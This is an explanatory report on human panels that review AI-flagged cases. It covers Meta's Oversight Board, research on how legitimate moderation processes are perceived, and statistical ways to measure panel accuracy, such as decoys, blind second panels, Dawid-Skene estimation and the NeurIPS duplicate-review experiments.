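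So far the Board has kept criticising Meta. In April 2025 it criticised the company for ending its American fact-checking programme "hastily", and Carozza said afterwards that he had no reason to think Meta had "soured on the board" (The Star, *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025). In October 2026 it criticised Meta again for removing posts about the "No Kings" protests and a Brazilian election, which Meta blamed on technical glitches (Combs, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, 2026). This public criticism is good evidence that the Board isn't a mouthpiece for Meta, but it doesn't show whether members soften some decisions to protect the budget.

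Meta also influences the Board in other ways. It appoints the trustees, the Board can't change its procedure for reviewing cases without Meta's consent, and whole categories, such as private messages and spam, are outside the Board's reach. The Board chooses freely among the remaining cases, which is a real safeguard. But it doesn't choose at random, so a user whose post raises no interesting question has almost no chance of a hearing.

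The Board answers complaints about its small caseload by saying that one case can change a rule for everyone. By August 2025 it had made 317 recommendations, and it says that Meta has implemented, is implementing or reports already following 74% of them. Published information confirms full or partial implementation of 107, about a third. On the Board's advice, Meta now lets users avoid a penalty for a first, less serious violation by completing a short educational exercise. Nearly 3 million users started the exercise within three months, and more than 80% of them finished it.

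The reply works for faulty rules but does little for someone whose post a reviewer misread, because the rule was fine and no recommendation will restore the post. Dawn's *facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reports that the Board acknowledged "frustrations" in its own five-year review.

### Whose decisions people accept

Platforms set up expert boards and user juries partly to make their decisions easier to accept. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) tested whether these panels have that effect. The researchers expected people to see juries of ordinary users as the most legitimate, because juries are independent and democratic.

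The 93 participants were American Facebook users recruited online. The researchers chose nine real posts about violence, hate speech and misinformation on which people strongly disagreed. Each participant saw four of them, each with a decision to remove the post or leave it up. The survey attributed one decision to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of users. The researchers had assigned the decisions at random, and told participants so only at the end.

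Participants then rated each process on five questions, such as whether it could be trusted and whether Facebook should keep using it. The total score had a possible range of 20 points. Expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms and 1.68 points higher than juries. They scored 1.02 points higher than contractors, but that difference could have been due to chance, as could the differences among contractors, algorithms and juries.

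Agreement with the decision mattered much more than the process used to reach it. The score was about 7.4 points higher among people who most strongly agreed with an outcome than among those who most strongly disagreed, four times the largest gap between processes. Changing the panel will therefore not make most people happy with a decision they think is wrong.

At the end, participants picked the best and worst processes:

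| | Most trustworthy | Least trustworthy | Most impartial | Least impartial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | 14% | 35% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | 30% | 34% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | 41% | 9% | 28% | 8% |
| User jury | 28% | 27% | 18% | 36% |

Half of the participants thought the algorithm was the most impartial, yet about a third thought it was the least trustworthy. Many said it would miss context. In written answers, 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% worried that nobody would vet jurors properly. Still, 42% said in some form that groups were more trustworthy or impartial than individuals, which is encouraging for panels of any kind.

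The experiment was limited by its brief descriptions, which left participants to imagine what the experts were experts in. Participants were also judging other people's posts, and someone who has just lost an account may see things differently. None of the descriptions combined an AI flag with a human vote. The algorithm's involvement might make such a panel seem more impartial or less trustworthy.

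### From 65 cases a year to thousands a day

A platform that receives 10,000 flags a day gets as many in under ten minutes as the Oversight Board decided cases in all of 2024. It can't give each flag a five-member panel, outside experts and a review by the rest of the board, but it can use Venire's idea of deciding which flags need a panel.

Suppose that any two validators disagree on 18% of flags, as in the running example, and that a third votes only when the first two split. Even if every one of those splits falls among the cases sent to panels, the savings are substantial:

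| Flags sent to a panel | Votes needed for 10,000 flags |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 |
| 30% | at most 14,800 |
| 60% | at most 17,800 |
| All | 21,800 |

The platform saves about a third of the votes at 30% and about a fifth at 60%. Koshy and colleagues measured agreement with a majority, not correct decisions about AI flags, so it is less certain that the platform also keeps nearly all the benefit of full panels.

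A model trained on past votes also misses errors that all the validators share. If they all misread the same slang, the model will predict agreement and send none of those posts to a panel. The platform should therefore also send a random sample of the other flags to panels whose members have varied backgrounds. In the 30% version, sampling 2% of the remaining 7,000 flags would add 140 panels and roughly 165 votes a day.

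Some of the Board's rules are easy to apply at any scale. Software can require every member of a panel to vote, replace those who don't, and keep a seat for someone who knows the region. The Board's rule on copies may be even more useful. When the Board decides a case, Meta has to look for identical posts in a similar context and treat them the same way if it can. A platform that groups copies before review could use a much better panel for each group. For 1,000 copies of one post, separate two-of-three panels would need about 2,180 votes and would reach conflicting decisions. One panel of seven would need seven votes and, if its members' errors were independent, would be wrong far less often. A mistake would affect all 1,000 copies, so the platform should reopen the decision if a user points to a context that the panel didn't see.

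The timing of these panels is harder to transfer to AI-flagged cases. Even the Board's expedited limit of 30 days is too long for most posts. One of the Reddit moderators told Koshy and colleagues that after three days "the post is gone", and another suggested letting a single moderator act at once and using the panel to reverse bad decisions. That arrangement suits removing a comment better than reporting someone to the police, because a police report can't be taken back.

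An expert board could sit above the daily panels to work on rules that panelists keep disagreeing about, but it shouldn't be there to catch individual mistakes. If panels decided 10,000 flags a day and got 2.8% wrong, they would make 280 mistakes daily, more than four times the number of cases the Oversight Board decided in all of 2024.

Pan and colleagues suggest adding an expert to user juries and telling people when several reviewers have looked at a post. Both are practical for a panel of three, which could reserve one seat for a trained specialist and tell the user in its notice that several people reviewed the post. They also suggest public reputation scores for jurors, but these would be riskier because they could weaken jurors' anonymity.

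## Measuring whether a panel is right

A platform whose panels make 280 mistakes a day won't find those mistakes in its totals. The share of flags the panels upheld is the easiest figure to publish, but it is a very poor measure of accuracy.

### 39 warnings out of 42

The American Heart Association used an AI tool to check 8,477 abstracts submitted to its 2024 Scientific Sessions conference. The tool looked for AI-written text, authors working outside their field and inaccurate references. It flagged 42 abstracts, and expert reviewers cleared three of them. Goodell, Beaty and colleagues call the process "efficient and accurate" in *Enhancing Research Integrity in Abstract Submissions With a Hybrid AI-Human Review Process*. Two of the five authors work for the company that owns the tool.

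The experts upheld 39 of the AI's 42 warnings (93%). That would happen if the AI was right about those 39 abstracts and the experts judged all 42 correctly, or if the AI was right only half the time and the experts accepted 93% of its warnings whether or not they were right. In the second case, about 20 of the 39 upheld warnings would be wrong. Goodell and colleagues don't report how many of the other 8,435 abstracts had problems. If one in a hundred did, the tool missed about 84, twice as many as it flagged.

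The share of flags that a panel upholds, *u*, depends on three things:

*u* = *bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*

Here *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of well-founded flags that the panel upholds, and *f* is the share of unfounded flags that it upholds. The overall share of flags upheld isn't enough to determine all three. A two-of-three panel in the running example upholds 31% of flags, but so would a panel that ignored the evidence and upheld 31% at random. VACnet's high conviction rate was ambiguous for the same reason.

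### Five ways to check

| Method | What it can detect | What it can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys (cases with known answers) | Both kinds of error, including shared ones | Errors on the kinds of cases that nobody can settle |
| A second panel that decides the same case blind | Decisions that depend on who was drawn | Mistakes that both panels make |
| Later evidence | Mistakes that events expose, even if everyone agreed | Mistakes that leave no trace |
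| Successful appeals | Wrongful upholds that someone contests | Wrongful dismissals, and users who give up |
| Random checks of unflagged cases | Problems that the AI missed | Problems that the checkers miss too |

Decoys are the most direct method, but an organisation should give each one to a whole panel to see whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose every validator wrongly upholds 10% of unfounded decoys, and a panel of three judges 200 of them. If the members err independently, all three will probably never be wrong on the same decoy. If 5% of unfounded flags fool everyone, all three will be wrong on about ten. Testing the members on different decoys would show a 10% error rate either way.

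Someone also has to decide which answers are right. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists, using the same guidelines and transcripts, often disagreed about which of an AI system's flags were meaningful. The system's measured accuracy therefore depended on whose judgement counted as correct. Decoys from old, settled cases avoid some of this problem, but they are probably easier than live cases. An organisation that also trains people on decoys needs a separate, secret set for measurement, or scores may rise only because validators have learned what decoys look like.

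Later evidence can reveal mistakes that every reviewer made, as when a cancer appears after two readers and an arbiter have cleared a mammogram. This evidence is less useful when the panel's decision changes what happens next. An attack can show that a panel was wrong to dismiss a flag. But if the panel upholds the flag and the police visit the user, a year without an attack could mean either that the flag was a false alarm or that the visit prevented an attack.

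The share of appeals that succeed depends heavily on who appeals. A two-of-three panel in the running example upholds 312 flags, 20 of them wrongly. If half of the wrongly judged users appeal, along with a tenth of the others, an appeals body that makes no mistakes will overturn 10 of 39 decisions, or 26%. If everyone appealed, it would overturn 6%, even though the panel's decisions were the same. Neither figure would include the panel's eight wrongful dismissals unless the people harmed by them could also appeal.

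Random checks of unflagged cases need large samples when problems are rare. If experts had checked 300 of the 8,435 unflagged abstracts and found nothing wrong, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 1% had problems, but that could still have been as many as 84 abstracts. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reporting random samples separately from samples weighted toward risky cases, because only a random sample can estimate the overall rate.

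### Accuracy from disagreement

Disagreement is cheaper to measure because nobody needs to know the right answers. Suppose that two validators each have an error rate of *e* and err independently. They split when exactly one of them is wrong, so the split rate is

*d* = 2*e*(1 − *e*), which gives *e* = (1 − √(1 − 2*d*)) / 2.

If they split on 18% of cases, *e* is 0.1 and each is right 90% of the time. (The equation has a second solution, in which each is wrong 90% of the time, so the method also assumes that validators do better than chance.)

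Shared errors make this estimate far too optimistic. In the earlier shared-error example, validators never split on the 5% of unfounded flags that fool everyone. On the other 95%, each is wrong 5.3% of the time, so they split on 0.95 × 2 × 0.053 × 0.947, or about 9.5% of all unfounded flags. From that split rate, the formula gives an error rate of 5%, half the true rate of 10%, because it misses the mistakes that all validators make together.

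When two validators answer yes-or-no questions that have a right answer, their average error rate is at least half the rate at which they disagree, because one of them is wrong each time they split. This holds however their errors are related. A high disagreement rate can therefore prove that validators are making mistakes, but they may still be making many when the rate is low.

### Dawid and Skene's method

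The split rate also lumps everyone together, and it mixes wrongful upholds with wrongful dismissals. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates separately when nobody knows the true answers. They were working on errors in patient records. For a pool of validators, the method could go like this:

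1. Treat the majority vote on each flag as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each validator's votes with those answers to estimate how often she wrongly upholds and wrongly dismisses.
3. Use these error rates and the estimated base rate to recalculate the probability that each flag is well-founded. Votes from more accurate validators now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

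Three validators are usually enough to estimate the base rate and each validator's two error rates, which makes seven unknowns. Their votes can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data provide seven independent numbers. With two validators, there are five unknowns and only three numbers. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows that two validators can still be enough if they judge two groups of cases with different base rates and make errors at the same rates in both.

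The method assumes that validators err independently, which *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls its key assumption. When three medical tests do not err independently, the estimates "clearly have no basis", according to *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007).

Suppose that, in the shared-error example, validators make independent mistakes on well-founded flags and there is plenty of data. The method would estimate the wrongful uphold rate at 5.3% instead of 10% and the base rate at 33% instead of 30%, because it would treat most of the flags that misled all three validators as well-founded. An organisation relying on these estimates would expect a two-of-three panel to wrongly uphold about five in every 1,000 flags, when the real number is 40.

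With three validators, the estimates use all seven numbers, leaving none to test the assumption that validators make errors independently. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of genetic tests, explains that checking this requires more than three tests of the same sample. It found no convincing sign of correlated errors between laboratory methods, so errors are sometimes independent. The assumption is less likely to hold for validators who share a rulebook and a case file. An organisation with panels of three could send some flags to five people to check whether their votes fit the assumption.

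Adding judges doesn't remove the problem if the calculation still ignores shared errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs an example with three AI judges. A calculation that assumed the judges' errors were independent gave the wrong answer a probability close to 1, even though it used each judge's true accuracy.

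Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that every question has one right answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the method to two collections of safety ratings and found that it treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence. On a question such as whether a joke is harassment, an organisation using the method could give less weight to validators merely because they hold a minority view.

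### Two committees, the same papers

The best-known tests of whether a second panel would reach the same decision come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Its committees judge research papers rather than AI-flagged cases, but few organisations have sent so many cases through the whole process twice.

In 2014 the conference's programme chairs randomly selected 170 of 1,678 submissions and divided the reviewers at random into two committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that both committees judged the selected papers and that 166 papers completed the process. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They told authors, but not reviewers, about the duplicates, and gave the copies the numbers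 of withdrawn submissions so that they would not stand out.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 | 203 |
| Accepted by neither, or withdrawn | 101 | 580 |
| Share on which the committees split | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Expected share if committees accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

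The committees did better than chance, but about half of the accepted papers got in because of which committee reviewed them. In 24 cases in 2021, two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous, so a unanimous decision by one panel doesn't guarantee that another would agree.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers of split papers why the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer called the paper borderline. In 45%, the reviewer stood by the original decision, and in just 7% the reviewer thought the other committee was right. Some splits arose because one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

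The 2021 split rate is an imperfect measure. It counts 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Some authors also replied in detail only to the committee that seemed more favourable, which may have widened the gap between the two committees.

Reviewers could also flag papers for a separate ethics review, which is closer to what an AI does when it flags cases. Of the 882 papers, one committee flagged 23 and the other flagged 22, with only three in common. Yet the two committees agreed on 96% of papers, because both left most papers unflagged. An operator whose validators rarely uphold a flag could advertise a similar rate of agreement.

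Validators can agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if both committees had chosen papers by counting references, their decisions would have been perfectly consistent and wrong. They add that when errors are unavoidable, inconsistent ones may be preferable, since consistent errors would shut out the same kind of paper every time. A platform whose validators tend to misread jokes in a dialect faces the same choice between consistent and inconsistent errors.

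Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 reviewers' scores with the papers' citations seven years later. Scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but not at picking out the best. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but they don't depend on the judgment of a second committee with the same habits as the first.

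In the shared-error example, two separate two-of-three panels would each wrongly uphold 5.8% of unfounded flags but disagree with each other on only 1.5% of them. A second panel is therefore more informative if its members come from a different pool and have different training.

### How often juries are right

Courts almost never find out whether a verdict was correct, but a judge can give a second opinion on the same trial. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2006) used data on 290 American criminal trials from 2000 and 2001 in which judges said how they would have decided. Judge and jury agreed in 77% of cases, compared with the 62% expected by chance given how often each favoured conviction. In about three-quarters of the disagreements, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted.

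Spencer didn't assume that the judges were right. A 77% agreement rate is a 23% split rate, and the disagreement formula turns that into an accuracy of 87%. Spencer treats this as a probable upper limit, for two reasons:

- Judge and jury hear the same evidence, so misleading testimony can fool both. They then agree on a wrong verdict, which the formula counts as a sign of accuracy.
- Judges may be more accurate than juries. If they are right ten percentage points more often, the estimate for juries falls to 82%.

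To separate the two kinds of error, Spencer built a statistical model that also used judges' and jurors' ratings of the evidence. It estimated that juries convicted 25% of defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 14% of those who were guilty. It also estimated that about 72% of defendants were guilty. These figures imply that out of 100 defendants, juries wrongly convicted roughly seven, or about one in ten of those they convicted, and wrongly acquitted roughly ten.

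These estimates are uncertain. The 25% figure has a standard error of seven percentage points, and the model does not account for strong but misleading evidence that may have fooled both judge and jury. The trials came from four places that researchers had not chosen at random. They chose two because juries there often failed to agree, and the data exclude trials with no verdict. Spencer warns against applying the results to other courts. Still, the agreement rate itself seems fairly stable. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues) found essentially the same rate in this data as a classic study had found almost 50 years earlier.

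An organisation could copy Spencer's design by asking a specialist to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the panel's votes. If the specialist gets a fuller case file than the panel did, the comparison can also expose mistakes caused by missing evidence.

### What an operator would have to publish

Outsiders need more than a total of upheld flags to judge a panel. The most useful figures would be these:

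| Figures | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|
| Cases scanned, flags raised, and flags upheld, dismissed or left to the default outcome | How much the panels decide, and how often they uphold |
| Right and wrong decisions by whole panels on well-founded and unfounded decoys, and who set the answers | Both error rates |
| Decoys that every panel member got wrong | How common shared errors are |
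| Split votes under each rule, on decoys and on real flags | Which rules divide validators, and whether the decoys are too easy |
| Cases sent to a second blind panel, and how many it decided differently | How much depends on the draw |
| Unflagged cases checked at random, and problems found | How much the AI misses |
| Appeals made and won, and decisions that later evidence contradicted | Which mistakes came to light |

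The operator should report counts as well as percentages. Abou Mrad and colleagues constructed an example in which clinicians rated five of 100 AI-written medical notes as unsafe. An AI judge passed all five and wrongly rejected five safe ones, yet it agreed with the clinicians on 90% of the notes. A table with counts for the four possible results would show that the judge caught none of the unsafe notes.

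With these figures, the share upheld becomes useful. Suppose that panels uphold 97.2% of well-founded decoys, 2.8% of unfounded ones and 31.1% of real flags. An outsider can rearrange the earlier equation to find the base rate:

*b* = (*u* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.311 − 0.028) / (0.972 − 0.028) = 0.30.

About 30% of the real flags were therefore well-founded, and about 6% of the upheld flags were mistakes. These estimates are reliable only if the decoys are as hard to judge as the real flags. If panels split on 27% of real flags but only 10% of decoys, the decoys are probably too easy, and the true error rates are higher than the published rates.
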